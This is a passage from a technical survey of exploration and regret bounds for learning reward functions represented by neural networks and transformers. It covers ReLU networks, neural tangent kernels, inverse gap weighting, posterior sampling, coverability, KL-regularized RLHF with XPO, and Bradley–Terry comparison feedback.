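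The ViOlin algorithm repeatedly fits a model and picks the response with the highest predicted reward, without using optimism. It fits the model to the rewards of recent responses and to the reward's slope and curvature in random directions, which the learner measures by trying nearby responses. If the model has the right slope at the previous response and that slope is not zero, maximizing the model's prediction must improve the true reward. The learner can stop improving only near a local maximum.

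The local regret is at most of order √(T · R_T)/ε², where R_T is the sequential Rademacher complexity of the prediction errors. This complexity measures how well a class can fit random signs that arrive one at a time, and is typically of order √T. For networks with one hidden layer and bounded weights, this gives a local regret of order T^(3/4)/ε² that depends only logarithmically on d.

This result requires an activation with bounded derivatives up to third order, which excludes the ReLU. It also requires scores without noise, because the learner divides differences between scores by very small step sizes. Dong and colleagues also prove that with Gaussian noise, even a class of d linear functions can require order d rounds before any algorithm finds an approximate local maximum.

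A local maximum may also be worthless. In a smoothed version of the positive neuron with a bias, the reward is zero over most of the ball. Every response in that region is a local maximum, so a learner that never leaves it has no local regret but loses almost 1/2 in every round.

The guarantee becomes global when the reward is concave, which happens if the activation is convex and increasing and all the output weights are negative. ViOlin's ordinary regret is then of order T^(7/8). Dong and colleagues describe these networks as a special case of input convex neural networks, which can have many layers. If every weight after the first layer is nonnegative, each layer preserves convexity, and a constant minus the output is a concave reward. If rewards are also between 0 and 1 with slopes of at most 1, the general result for concave rewards bounds the DEC by order d⁴/γ, up to logarithmic factors.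 This bound holds with noise and does not depend on the network's width or depth.

### Sums of neurons without biases

Xu, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits with ReLU Neural Networks*, prove √T regret for a class of networks that are not concave. Their reward is a sum of k neurons,

f(a) = Σ relu(⟨θ_i, a⟩), summed over i = 1, …, k,

with responses on the unit sphere. There are no biases, every θ_i has length 1, and any two neurons are at least α₀ apart, in the sense that ‖θ_i − θ_j‖ and ‖θ_i + θ_j‖ are both at least α₀.

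Trying a and −a is no longer enough, because f(a) − f(−a) = ⟨Σ θ_i, a⟩ gives only the sum of the weight vectors. Xu and colleagues separate the neurons by their kinks. Neuron i has a kink at the boundary ⟨θ_i, a⟩ = 0, and the other neurons are linear almost everywhere near it, so a network that predicts well there must have a neuron close to θ_i or −θ_i.

Their algorithm first tries random responses until it has located every neuron approximately. From then on it avoids responses close to any boundary. For the remaining responses it knows which neurons are active, apart from possible sign errors, so the reward is linear in a known list of kd features. A further kd features absorb the sign errors. The algorithm then runs an optimistic method for linear rewards, and its total regret is at most of order

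k¹⁴ d³ · max(1/ν⁸, d⁴) + kd√T,

up to logarithmic factors. Here ν is the smallest value of |⟨θ_i, a⋆⟩|, which measures how far the best response is from the nearest boundary. If ν were tiny, the algorithm would need very accurate estimates to avoid discarding the best response.

The algorithm requires the gap ν as an input. A second version starts with a guess ν₀, lowers it from one batch of rounds to the next, and has a stated regret bound of order k¹⁴d⁷ + k¹⁴d³T^(1/4) + kd√T. This bound omits a term in the proof for the early batches, in which the guess is still too high, because that term does not grow with T. With the batch sizes that Xu and colleagues suggest, the term is proportional to (ν₀/ν)³², a factor of 10³² if the first guess is ten times too high.

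Xu and colleagues prove that ν is always positive, without giving a lower bound. A short calculation provides one. A sum of ReLUs is the maximum, over all subsets S of the neurons, of ⟨θ_S, a⟩, where θ_S is the sum of the weight vectors in S. The best response therefore points along the longest θ_S. Adding or removing one neuron j cannot make that vector longer. Expanding ‖θ_S ± θ_j‖² ≤ ‖θ_S‖² gives |⟨θ_S, θ_j⟩| ≥ 1/2, and since θ_S has length at most k,

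ν ≥ 1/(2k).

The learner can use 1/(2k) from the start, so it needs no batches and the 32nd power disappears. The separation α₀ still matters, because the condition for telling neurons apart requires random exploration for order k¹³d³/α₀⁸ rounds. The published bound treats α₀ as a constant.

The rest is polynomial in k, d and 1/α₀, but very large. With two well-separated neurons and d = 200, random exploration lasts about 10²⁰ rounds, ignoring constants. Xu and colleagues used only 20 exploratory rounds in their simulations. Over 1,000 rounds and 50 trials, with 1,000 random responses to choose from in each round, their algorithm had lower regret than a linear method and three versions of NeuralUCB, an optimistic method based on neural networks. The large powers are therefore probably an artifact of the proof.

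These results are consistent with the exponential lower bound. Every neuron in the sum is active on half of the sphere, so a random response has an even chance of activating it, but would almost never activate a neuron with a bias of 1/2. The regret bound also implies that the constrained DEC of this class is polynomial in k, d and 1/α₀. It does not bound the GEC, because the algorithm applies optimism only to the linear problem it constructs.

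### Very wide networks and the effective dimension

Another approach keeps the network general and makes it extremely wide. During training, the weights of a very wide network barely move from their random starting values, so its output is almost linear in the gradient taken at those values. The inner products of these gradients form the neural tangent kernel, and learning with the network is similar to learning a linear function of very many fixed features.

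Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Thompson Sampling*, use this for posterior sampling. In each round the learner has K responses to choose from. It draws a reward for each from a normal distribution, whose mean is the network's prediction and whose variance depends on how much the response's gradient differs from those of earlier responses. It then picks the response with the highest draw. The regret is of order d̃√T, up to logarithmic factors and a norm of the reward function, where the effective dimension is

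d̃ = log det(I + H/λ) / log(1 + TK/λ).

Here H is the matrix of kernel values between all TK responses offered over the T rounds, and λ is close to 1. If the responses' features lie close to a low-dimensional space, most eigenvalues of H are near zero and d̃ stays small.

Otherwise d̃ grows with T. The theorem assumes that every eigenvalue of H is at least some λ₀ > 0, and it follows directly from the definition that

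d̃ ≥ TK · log(1 + λ₀/λ) / log(1 + TK/λ).

If λ₀ does not shrink as more responses arrive, d̃ is almost proportional to T and the regret bound exceeds T. A useful bound requires d̃ to stay below √T, so λ₀ must fall at least as fast as 1/(K√T), up to logarithmic factors. Some responses must then look more and more like combinations of the others.

For responses spread over the whole sphere, Xu and colleagues cite Kassraie and Krause's bound of order T^((d−1)/d) on the information gain, which is closely related to d̃, for a network with one hidden layer. Multiplying this by √T gives a regret bound of at least T for every d ≥ 2. A refined algorithm by Kassraie and Krause achieves regret of order T^((2d−1)/(2d)). With d = 200, the exponent is 399/400, so halving the average regret takes 2⁴⁰⁰ times as many rounds.

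Dong and colleagues instead start from a lower bound. No algorithm can find the maximum of their hard functions in polynomially many rounds, so they conclude that the effective dimension must be exponential in d for these functions. Strictly, this shows only that either the effective dimension or the norm of the reward function must be large, since the regret bound contains both.

The required width is also unrealistic. Zhang and colleagues require it to grow at least as fast as T¹³, which is 10³⁹ for a thousand rounds. They got good results in experiments with a width of 100 and attribute the discrepancy to the limits of current theory. The theorem does not cover networks of ordinary width, whose features change during training.

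### A linear head on frozen features

Developers can also hold the features fixed. Suppose a pretrained language model turns each response into a vector φ(a) of n numbers, and human feedback is used to train only a linear function of this vector, so the reward is ⟨w, φ(a)⟩. This is a linear problem in n dimensions, however complicated φ may be.

All the linear bounds then apply with n in place of d. The information ratio of posterior sampling is at most n/2 (Russo and Van Roy), and the DEC is at most n/(4γ) (Foster and colleagues). The GEC is at most of order n log T, because the information gain of n bounded features is of that order. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions* (2018) proves a regret bound of order n√(T log T) for posterior sampling that does not depend on the number of possible responses, which is enormous for long texts. With 4,096 features,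 this bound falls below T after about 17 million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Reward models with more complex heads are harder to learn. For rewards that are quadratic in n features, *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (2025) lists an eluder dimension of order n² log(1/ε), which is at least 17 million for 4,096 features. Adding a single ReLU neuron with a bias on top of the features makes the problem exponentially hard again if the features can point in every direction.

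Freezing the features requires a much stronger realizability assumption. If no linear head describes the true reward, the learner may settle on a suboptimal response and lose the same amount in every round. The hidden-string rewards show how many features this assumption can require. No two of the e^(d/8) strings from before agree in more than three quarters of their positions. The reward for hidden string i is 1/2 on string i and zero on the others, so the matrix of these rewards is half the identity matrix and has rank e^(d/8). A linear head on n features produces matrices of rank at most n, so representing all of these rewards requires at least e^(d/8) features.

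### Transformers and rewards learned from real text

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published bound on the GEC, the DEC or the information ratio of a class of transformers or attention layers. Recent work on online RLHF either assumes fixed features or states its bounds in terms of a complexity measure that it leaves unevaluated. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026), for example, bounds an eluder dimension for preferences that are bilinear in given features. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* and *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* allow any class and prove regret that grows only logarithmically in T. But their bounds, like that of *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, depend on a form of eluder dimension that is exponential for transformers because of the hidden-string rewards.

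Existing bounds for transformers concern learning from data the learner did not choose. *Approximation Bounds for Transformer Networks with Application to Regression* (2025) bounds their VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which a class can produce every pattern of signs. The proof counts the arithmetic operations and exponentials in a forward pass, and the number of exponentials grows with the square of the string's length. *Approximation Error Upper and Lower Bounds for Hölder Class with Transformers* (2026) uses a similar bound and remarks that it should be tighter. Even an exact VC dimension would not determine how many rounds exploration takes. The hidden-string class has only 2^d functions, so its VC dimension is at most d, yet every learner needs exponentially many rounds.

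A polynomial guarantee for transformers therefore requires an assumption about the reward, the available responses or the learner's starting point, in addition to assumptions about the architecture and the size of the weights.

For rewards learned from real text, each of these assumptions may be reasonable. Hidden-string rewards are hard because they give no credit for partial success. If raters reported the fraction of matching tokens, m/d, the reward would be linear in a. Without noise, d + 1 well-chosen strings would then reveal the answer. Human raters usually prefer a partly correct answer to a useless one. Some tasks are closer to the worst case, such as writing a program that is rewarded only if it passes every test.

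The starting point matters just as much, because a pretrained model does not guess uniformly. If it got each token of the hidden string right with probability 0.7, independently, then with d = 200 about one response in twenty would earn a positive reward, compared with fewer than one in 70 billion for uniform guessing. Starting from such a response, the learner could change one token at a time and see whether the score rises or falls by 2/d. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves that regret can stay bounded forever under conditions on the reward class and on the responses the base model can produce.

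Hard rewards may also be rare. If one task in a thousand has a hidden-string reward, a learner that ignores this possibility loses at most 0.0005 per round on average across tasks. A Bayesian analysis can account for this rarity through the prior, but the GEC and the DEC cannot, because they treat rare and common functions in the class alike. Nobody has measured how often such rewards arise in human feedback.

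## Bounds that hold for any network when responses are few or well covered

The hidden-string rewards are hard because the learner has to pick from an enormous number of strings. A developer can instead have the language model generate K candidates for each prompt and let the learner pick one of those. The DEC is then at most (K − 1)/(4γ) for every reward class, so a transformer reward is no harder to explore than a table of K unrelated numbers.

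From this we can also work out how many responses the earlier lower bounds need. For the positive neuron with a bias, the DEC is at least 1/8 when γ = e^(d/8)/3. With K responses it cannot exceed (K − 1)/(4γ), so K must be more than e^(d/8)/6, which is 12 billion for d = 200.

### Inverse gap weighting

Foster and Rakhlin compute the DEC exactly for unrestricted rewards, where any list of K numbers is a possible reward function. Fix a reference f̂ and the learner's distribution p, and suppose the opponent wants a particular response a⋆ to be the best one. It gains by raising the reward of a⋆ and lowering the others, but it pays γ times the squared change at each response, weighted by how often the learner tries that response. Its best choice is to lower every reward by 1/(2γ) and then raise the reward of a⋆ by 1/(2γ · p(a⋆)). The value of the game becomes

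f̂(a⋆) − E_{a∼p}[f̂(a)] + 1/(4γ · p(a⋆)) − 1/(4γ).

The third term is large for a response that the learner rarely tries, because the opponent can assign it a high reward with little penalty.

The opponent picks the a⋆ that makes this expression largest. If it instead drew a⋆ from p, the first two terms would cancel on average and the third would average K/(4γ). A maximum is never below an average, so the learner can't push the value below (K − 1)/(4γ). It reaches exactly this value by making the expression equal for all a⋆, which requires

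p(a) = 1 / ( λ + 4γ · [f̂(â) − f̂(a)] ).

Here â is the best response under f̂, and λ is the number between 1 and K that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Under this rule, called inverse gap weighting, the learner tries a response less often the further its predicted reward falls below the best one.

Suppose K = 8, γ = 1,000, and the reward model rates one candidate above seven others that are tied. If the gap is 0.1, the learner picks the top candidate 98% of the time and each of the others 0.25%. If the gap is 0.01, these figures are 83% and 2.4%.

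A network can produce only some lists of K numbers, and a smaller class never has a larger DEC, so the bound holds for any architecture. With the best choice of γ, the regret bound for E2D becomes

Reg(T) ≤ √( (K − 1) · T · Est ),

or √(7 · T · Est) for eight candidates. A learner that explores uniformly at a fixed rate has a weaker bound, of order (K · Est)^(1/3) · T^(2/3), because it keeps trying candidates that it already knows to be poor. Inverse gap weighting is also cheap to compute, and Foster and Rakhlin list Uber and Expedia among the companies that have used it.

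The network still affects the bound through the estimation error Est. For a reward model with a billion weights, counting parameters gives an Est of order a billion times log T, so the regret bound exceeds T for at least the first seven billion rounds. But the bound also holds with the actual estimation error, whatever it is. If a pretrained network learns to predict scores from a few thousand ratings, exploring among eight candidates adds little regret.

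### Prompts do not add to the exploration term

In practice each round brings a new prompt x_t, and the learner may never see the same prompt twice. E2D handles this by solving the game separately in each round, for the predictions f̂_t(x_t, ·) at the current prompt. The proof works as before because it compares regret with squared error one round at a time. Foster and Rakhlin obtain

Reg(T) ≤ max_x dec_γ(F(x, ·)) · T + γ · Est,

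where F(x, ·) is the set of reward functions that the class allows at prompt x. The exploration term depends on the hardest single prompt, not on the number of prompts. With K candidates it is at most (K − 1)T/(4γ), even if an adversary picks the prompts.

Generalization from one prompt to another is now purely a prediction problem, and only Est depends on it. If the prompts are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the learner can refit an ordinary regression model each time the number of rounds doubles, instead of using an online regression method, and its regret bound has the same form.

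The same reasoning applies to some problems with infinitely many responses. Suppose the reward is ⟨φ(x, a), g(x)⟩, where φ gives n known features and g is any network that takes the prompt x as input. At a fixed prompt, this reward is linear in the features, so the DEC is at most of order n/γ however complicated g is.

These bounds compare the learner with the best of the K candidates, not with the best possible response. If none of eight candidates matches the hidden string in more than three quarters of its positions, all eight earn zero reward and the learner has no regret. The earlier pretrained model, which earned a positive reward about once in twenty attempts, would produce a useful response among eight candidates only about a third of the time. So instead of restricting the network, this approach assumes that a person or model has already put a good response on the list.

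### Posterior sampling with K candidates

Posterior sampling has similar guarantees. Zhang measures exploration by the decoupling coefficient, which applies to one prompt at a time. Draw a candidate f from a distribution q, and let a_f be the response that f ranks highest. The decoupling coefficient is the smallest D such that for every q

E_f [ f(a_f) − f⋆(a_f) ] ≤ √( D · E_{f,a} [ (f(a) − f⋆(a))² ] ),

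where a on the right is the best response of a second, independent draw from q. The online decoupling coefficient of Dann and colleagues tests f on responses from earlier rounds. Zhang's version tests it on a fresh draw for the same prompt, so it doesn't matter whether earlier prompts were similar.

D is at most K for any reward class, because the proof does not depend on the form of f. Let p_a be the probability that a drawn candidate ranks response a highest. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, response a contributes at most √(p_a · E_f[(f(a) − f⋆(a))²]) to the left-hand side. Summing the K terms and applying the inequality again gives the right-hand side with D = K.

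Zhang's regret bound for feel-good Thompson sampling with N candidates, including constants, is 4√((K + 2) · T · log N). It holds even if an adversary chooses each prompt after seeing the whole history.

Ordinary posterior sampling needs a different information ratio once there are prompts. *Lifting the Information Ratio* (Neu, Papini and colleagues, 2022) shows why with an example in which the score of one poor response reveals the best response to the current prompt. A learner that always picks this poor response gains a lot of information about the best response to each prompt, so its information ratio is small. But the information is useless for the next prompt, and regret grows in proportion to T.

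Their lifted information ratio replaces information about the best response with information about the true parameter θ⋆:

ρ_t = ( expected regret of round t )² / ( information that the score gives about θ⋆ ).

If each score is 0 or 1, this ratio is at most 2K for posterior sampling, for any prior and reward class. With N candidates, the regret averaged over the prior is then at most √(2K · T · log N). The prior must be correct, and whoever picks the prompts may look at the history but must not know θ⋆.

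Neu and colleagues also cover networks with continuous weights. Suppose a rater gives a thumbs-up with probability σ(f_θ(x, a)), where σ is the logistic function and f_θ is a network with P weights. If the weights have norm at most S, and the output changes by at most C per unit change in the weights, the Bayesian regret is at most

√( 2K · T · (P · log(2SCT + 1) + 1) ).

Unlike most results for logistic models, this bound does not deteriorate where the logistic curve is nearly flat.

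| Learner | Bound on the measure | Regret bound for K = 8 | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse gap weighting | DEC ≤ (K − 1)/(4γ) | √(7 · T · Est) | True reward in the class |
| Feel-good posterior sampling | Decoupling coefficient ≤ K | √(160 · T · log N) | True reward in the class |
| Posterior sampling | Lifted information ratio ≤ 2K | √(16 · T · log N), averaged over the prior | Correct prior, scores of 0 or 1, prompts chosen without knowing θ⋆ |

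All three regret bounds grow as √K, which is harmless for eight candidates but not for free text, where a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 8 × 10^469 strings of 100 tokens. Neu and colleagues suspect that the dependence on K can't be greatly reduced for nonlinear rewards, citing known lower bounds for ReLU rewards. They are right for networks in general, because the positive neuron with a bias remains exponentially hard even when log K and log N are both only d/8.

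### Optimism can fail with only two responses

Having few candidate responses does not make the eluder dimension small, because the dimension counts pairs of a prompt and a response. Foster and Rakhlin show this with an artificial reward class, and a single neuron gives the same result.

Suppose each prompt is a unit vector x and the learner has two responses. The plain response always has reward 1/4. The risky response has reward relu(⟨θ, x⟩ − 1/2), which is always zero because the true θ is zero. Let the prompts be the vectors v_1, …, v_N from before, with pairwise inner products at most 1/2. At prompt v_i, the candidate θ = v_i predicts a reward of 1/2 for the risky response, but at every earlier prompt it correctly predicts zero for that response. Pairing each prompt with the risky response therefore gives an eluder sequence of length N ≥ e^(d/8).

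An optimistic learner tries the risky response at every new prompt and loses 1/4 each time. For d = 200 and e^25 prompts, its total loss is 18 billion. Inverse gap weighting has a regret bound of √(T · Est) for two responses, which is about 19 million in this example if we ignore constants.

This is the positive neuron with a bias, which no algorithm can explore when the vector is the response. It becomes easy when the vector is the prompt, because a learner that misses a hidden reward then loses it only when that prompt comes up, rather than in every round.

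The GEC is no better than the eluder dimension here if the learner can choose an optimistic candidate after seeing each prompt. Each candidate overestimates the reward of the risky response by 1/2 and has no in-sample error, so the earlier calculation gives a GEC of at least T/64 for T up to N.

When prompts are random, an optimistic learner can avoid this problem by committing to one candidate before it sees the prompt. It picks the remaining candidate with the highest predicted reward, averaged over prompts, and then gives the response that this candidate ranks highest. In the example, each wrong candidate errs on only one prompt in N, so following it for a round loses at most 1/(4N) in expected reward. The general version of this result uses a property of the available policies instead of the reward class.

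### Coverability

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, start from offline learning, where someone else has collected the data. Let μ be the distribution of prompt–response pairs in the data. Its concentrability is the largest factor by which any policy under consideration makes some pair more likely than μ does. Offline learning works well if this factor is small. Coverability is the smallest concentrability that any distribution could achieve:

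C = min over μ, max over policies π and pairs (x, a), of ρ(x) · π(a|x) / μ(x, a),

where ρ is the distribution of prompts. The learner does not need to know the distribution μ that achieves the minimum.

With one response per round, the formula has a simple solution. The best μ gives each pair a weight proportional to the highest probability that any policy gives it, so

C = E_{x∼ρ} [ Σ_a max_π π(a|x) ].

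If each policy always gives the response that some candidate reward function ranks highest, C is the average number of different top-ranked responses per prompt. With K candidates, C is at most K, no matter how many prompts there are. In the example with a plain and a risky response, C is at most 2.

To see how coverability limits exploration, let d_t(z) be the probability that round t produces the pair z = (x, a), and let D_t(z) be the sum of these probabilities over earlier rounds. By the definition of C, d_t(z) never exceeds C · μ(z). For each pair, we split the rounds at the point where D_t(z) reaches C · μ(z).

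1. Before that point, the probabilities d_t(z) add up to at most 2C · μ(z). Errors are at most 1, so summing over all pairs gives a total error of at most 2C.
2. After that point, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the error in round t by the square root of Σ_z d_t(z)²/D_t(z), times the square root of the candidate's expected in-sample error. Since d_t(z) ≤ C · μ(z), and the ratios d_t(z)/D_t(z) for one pair add up to at most 2 log T, the first sum comes to at most 2C · log T over all rounds.

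Together these give

Σ_t E[ f_t(x_t, a_t) − f⋆(x_t, a_t) ] ≤ √( 2C log T · Σ_t Σ_{s<t} E[ (f_t(x_s, a_s) − f⋆(x_s, a_s))² ] ) + 2C.

This is the inequality that defines the GEC, with G = 2C log T and errors averaged over random prompts. The proof assumes only that the errors of f_t are at most 1, so it holds for a transformer as well as for a linear function. The optimistic learner's regret is of order √(C · T · log T · log|F|), up to smaller terms.

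Xie and colleagues prove the multi-step version for an existing optimistic algorithm. Over H steps, its regret is at most of order H√(C · T · log(TH|F|/δ) · log T). They assume completeness, meaning that applying the Bellman equation to any candidate gives another function in the class. With one step, completeness is the same as realizability.

They also introduce the sequential extrapolation coefficient (SEC), which is small if either coverability or the Bellman eluder dimension is small. In the one-step case it is the largest possible value of

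Σ_t ( E_{π_t}[f_t − f⋆] )² / max{ 1, Σ_{s<t} E_{π_s}[ (f_t − f⋆)² ] }

over all sequences of candidates f_t and policies π_t. The argument above bounds it by order C log T, and a further use of Cauchy–Schwarz shows that the GEC is at most the SEC.

The SEC can still be exponential for a single neuron. It allows any candidate to appear with any policy, and it squares the error, so underestimates count as much as overestimates. In the eluder sequence for the negative neuron, each response adds 0.2² = 0.04, and the total exceeds two billion for d = 200. The SEC's advantage over the eluder dimension comes from good coverage, which is missing when the learner can pick any point in a ball. Even linear rewards on the ball have an infinite coverability coefficient, because every direction is best under some candidate. They are still easy to explore, so good coverage is sufficient for efficient exploration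 but not necessary.

Coverability alone gives only weak bounds for free text. The full class of hidden-string rewards with d = 200 has one best response for each of 2^200 hidden strings, so C is about 10^60. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also bounds regret by coverability for general reward classes, and distinguishes covering states from covering whole trajectories. Covering states can be much easier if many histories lead to the same state. When a language model writes text, however, the state is the prompt and all the tokens so far, so covering every state at the last token means covering every string.

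### A KL penalty as a source of coverage

RLHF usually restricts policies in another way, by penalizing the learner for moving away from a base model π_ref. The regularized value of a policy is

J_β(π) = E_π[ r(x, a) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL divergence in the second term is the expected logarithm of π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x) when the response comes from π. For a reward function r, the policy with the highest regularized value is

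π_r(a|x) = π_ref(a|x) · exp(r(x, a)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1.

If rewards lie between 0 and R, the exponential is at most e^(R/β) and Z(x) is at least 1. No optimal policy can therefore make a response more than e^(R/β) times as likely as the base model does. Choosing π_ref as the covering distribution gives

C ≤ e^(R/β)

for every reward class and any number of possible strings. With a reward range of 5 and β = 1, this bound is 148. A transformer reward over all 8 × 10^469 strings then has no larger an exploration term than a choice among 148 candidates. With β = 0.1, the bound is 5 × 10^21.

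*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) uses coverability to analyse XPO, an algorithm for language models. XPO builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO rearranges the formula for π_r to express the reward as β · log(π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Each policy thus implies a reward function, and a class of policies Π replaces the reward class.

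Online DPO repeatedly fits a policy to the comparisons so far, draws two new responses from it and asks a rater to compare them. It can fail badly even when only two responses are possible. The XPO paper proves that for every β below about 0.087 there is a base model for which, with constant probability, every policy online DPO produces in the first ½ · e^(1/(8β)) rounds has a regularized value at least 1/8 below the best. For β = 0.01, that is about 134,000 rounds. The base model almost never gives the better response, so the learner does not discover it in that time. Coverability is at most 2 in this example, and a learner that deliberately tried both responses would avoid the problem.

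XPO draws one response from the current policy and the other from the base model. It also adds a term to the DPO objective that lowers the probability of the responses drawn from the base model. This makes the learner optimistic. Taking logarithms in the formula for π_r and averaging over the base model's responses gives

J_β(π_r) − E_{π_ref}[r] = −β · E_{π_ref}[ log( π_r(a|x)/π_ref(a|x) ) ].

The left-hand side is the improvement over the base model that r predicts. A policy that gives low probability to the base model's usual responses therefore implies a reward function that predicts a large improvement. Adding this term to online DPO takes a one-line code change, whereas earlier optimistic algorithms had to search over sets of candidate reward functions.

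Xie and colleagues prove that, up to logarithmic factors, XPO comes within ε of the best regularized value after a number of rounds of order

C · log|Π| / ε²,

times a factor that grows with the reward range because feedback consists of comparisons. Here C is the coverability of whole responses under the policies in Π, and Π must contain the best regularized policy. In a small experiment, XPO matched other versions of DPO with significantly less preference data.

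The guarantee holds even when the base model has poor coverage. In the two-response example, the base model covers the better response very poorly, but a distribution that picks each response with probability 1/2 covers every policy within a factor of 2. The base model matters only if no other distribution gives better coverage, in which case the fallback is e^(R/β).

### Why the exponential factor remains

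Without further assumptions, no algorithm can avoid a factor exponential in R/β. This follows from a direct calculation with the hidden-string rewards. In this example, d = 200, β = 0.1, and the rewards are scaled so that the hidden string earns 5. The base model chooses uniformly among e^25 strings, any two of which agree in at most three quarters of their positions.

The best regularized policy almost always gives the hidden string. Its reward is 5 and its penalty is 0.1 · 25 = 2.5, so its value is 2.5. A learner that has not found the string has an expected value of at most about zero. Scoring or comparing other strings only rules those strings out. Even if the learner tests two new strings each round, it needs about 18 billion rounds on average to find the hidden one.

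With e^(R/β) strings instead, the best regularized value is about β · log 2, and the same argument gives a regret of at least order β · e^(R/β). For rewards between 0 and 1, the bound by Wang and colleagues that avoids the eluder dimension contains the factor e^(2/β), so its exponent is at most twice as large as necessary. Removing the exponential requires stronger assumptions about the rewards or the available policies. One such assumption is that the reward is a linear head on frozen features, which helps even if the base model covers good responses poorly.

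Some offline algorithms need only a distribution that covers the best policy, but Xie and colleagues prove in their work on coverability that this weaker condition is not enough for efficient online exploration. With a single step, it is not enough because the best policy always covers itself perfectly, so every problem satisfies the condition, including the hidden strings.

The table compares the exploration factor C for the cases above and shows what the learner competes with in each.

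| Available responses | Bound on C | What the learner competes with |
|---|---|---|
| 8 candidates per prompt | 8 | The best of the 8 candidates |
| All strings of 100 tokens, no penalty | 8 × 10^469 | The best string |
| All strings, R = 5, β = 1 | 148 | The best regularized policy, which makes no string more than 148 times as likely |
| All strings, R = 5, β = 0.1 | 5 × 10^21 | The best regularized policy, which makes no string more than 5 × 10^21 times as likely |

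The penalty makes exploration easier by lowering the target. With β = 1, if the base model gives a response once in a million attempts, the best regularized policy gives it at most once in about 6,700, however good the response is. With β = 0.1, the policy could give that response almost every time, but the general guarantee would require more than 10^21 rounds of feedback.

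## What changes when the feedback is a comparison

Most of the bounds so far assume that raters give numerical scores. A comparison between two responses provides at most one bit of information, and it doesn't show how good either response is on its own. We therefore have to redefine the three measures for pairs of responses and check which of the earlier bounds still hold.

### The Bradley–Terry model

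Most of the theory uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that a rater prefers response a to response b with probability

σ( f⋆(a) − f⋆(b) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function.

When two responses have equal rewards, each wins the comparison half the time. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best response beats the worst only 73% of the time. A wider range describes more consistent raters, and with rewards from 0 to 5, the best response beats the worst 99.3% of the time.

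Adding a constant to every reward leaves all these probabilities unchanged, so the learner can never find out the absolute level of the rewards. It doesn't need to, because regret is also a difference between rewards.

The learner now picks a pair (a_t, b_t) in each round. We count both responses towards its regret, so the regret in a round is f⋆(a⋆) − ½[f⋆(a_t) + f⋆(b_t)]. *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* also counts both. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* counts only the response from the policy in training and draws the other from the base model, so the base model's response provides information without adding regret.

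### The three measures for pairs

For a candidate f, let D_f(a, b) = f(a) − f(b) be the reward difference it predicts, and let D⋆(a, b) be the true difference. For the eluder dimension and the GEC, we replace the error f(a) − f⋆(a) with D_f(a, b) − D⋆(a, b). The GEC is then the smallest G for which every sequence of candidates satisfies

Σ_t [ D_{f_t}(a_t, b_t) − D⋆(a_t, b_t) ] ≤ √( G · Σ_t Σ_{s<t} (D_{f_t}(a_s, b_s) − D⋆(a_s, b_s))² ) + 2√(GT) + εT.

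As before, a_t is the best response under f_t. The response b_t comes from a fixed rule, such as always using the same response or repeating the previous one. An optimistic learner picks as f_t the remaining candidate that predicts the largest advantage over b_t. Because f⋆ is still among the candidates, the predicted advantage is at least D⋆(a⋆, b_t), so the regret of a_t is at most the t-th term on the left. The earlier proof then bounds the total regret of the responses a_t, but not of the responses b_t.

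In the game that defines the DEC, the learner now picks a distribution p over pairs, and the reference q̂ gives a win probability for each pair:

dec_γ = max over q̂, min over p, max over f, of E_{(a,b)∼p} [ f(a_f) − ½(f(a) + f(b)) − γ · H²_f(a, b) ].

H²_f(a, b) is the squared Hellinger distance between a coin that lands heads with probability σ(D_f(a, b)) and one that lands heads with probability q̂(a, b). The regret bound for E2D still holds, because its proof only adds and subtracts the information term. The learner can form q̂ by averaging the candidates' win probabilities, weighted by how well each candidate fits past comparisons.

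The information ratio becomes the squared expected regret of the pair, divided by the information that the rater's choice gives about the best response.

All three versions depend on how much information a comparison gives about a reward difference. If two candidates predict differences between −1 and 1 that are δ apart, a short calculation gives H² ≥ δ²/21. Near a tie, H² is about δ²/16. For a score with Gaussian noise of variance 1, it is about δ²/4, so a comparison is roughly four to five times less informative than such a score.

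### The positive neuron with a bias

For the positive neuron with a bias, two responses that both lie more than 60 degrees from θ have zero reward, so the rater picks each with probability 1/2 for every such θ. If one response points along θ and the other has zero reward, the rater prefers the first with probability σ(1/2), or about 0.62. The squared Hellinger distance between this choice and a fair coin is only 0.015.

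The exponential lower bound therefore survives. Suppose that θ has a uniformly random direction. Until one of the learner's responses lands within 60 degrees of θ, every outcome is a fair coin and its choices are independent of θ. In T rounds it tries 2T responses, so it succeeds with probability at most 2T · e^(−d/8). Its expected regret is at least

(T/2) · (1 − 2T · e^(−d/8)).

With d = 200 and a billion rounds, this is about 486 million out of a possible 500 million.

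The DEC shows how much harder the problem has become. With a fair coin for every pair as the reference, the value of the game is at least

1/2 − 2e^(−d/8) · (1/2 + 0.0153γ).

This stays above 1/8 until γ reaches about 12 · e^(d/8), compared with 1.5 · e^(d/8) for numerical scores. Each comparison round tests two directions instead of one, but a successful test counts for only about a sixteenth as much.

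The GEC and the information ratio are also exponential. Every candidate assigns zero reward to the response a = 0, so if the learner always uses it as b_t, reward differences become plain rewards and the GEC is at least T/64 for T up to e^(d/8), as before. For posterior sampling with N equally likely candidates and two independent draws per round, the information ratio is at least about 4N, twice the figure for numerical scores.

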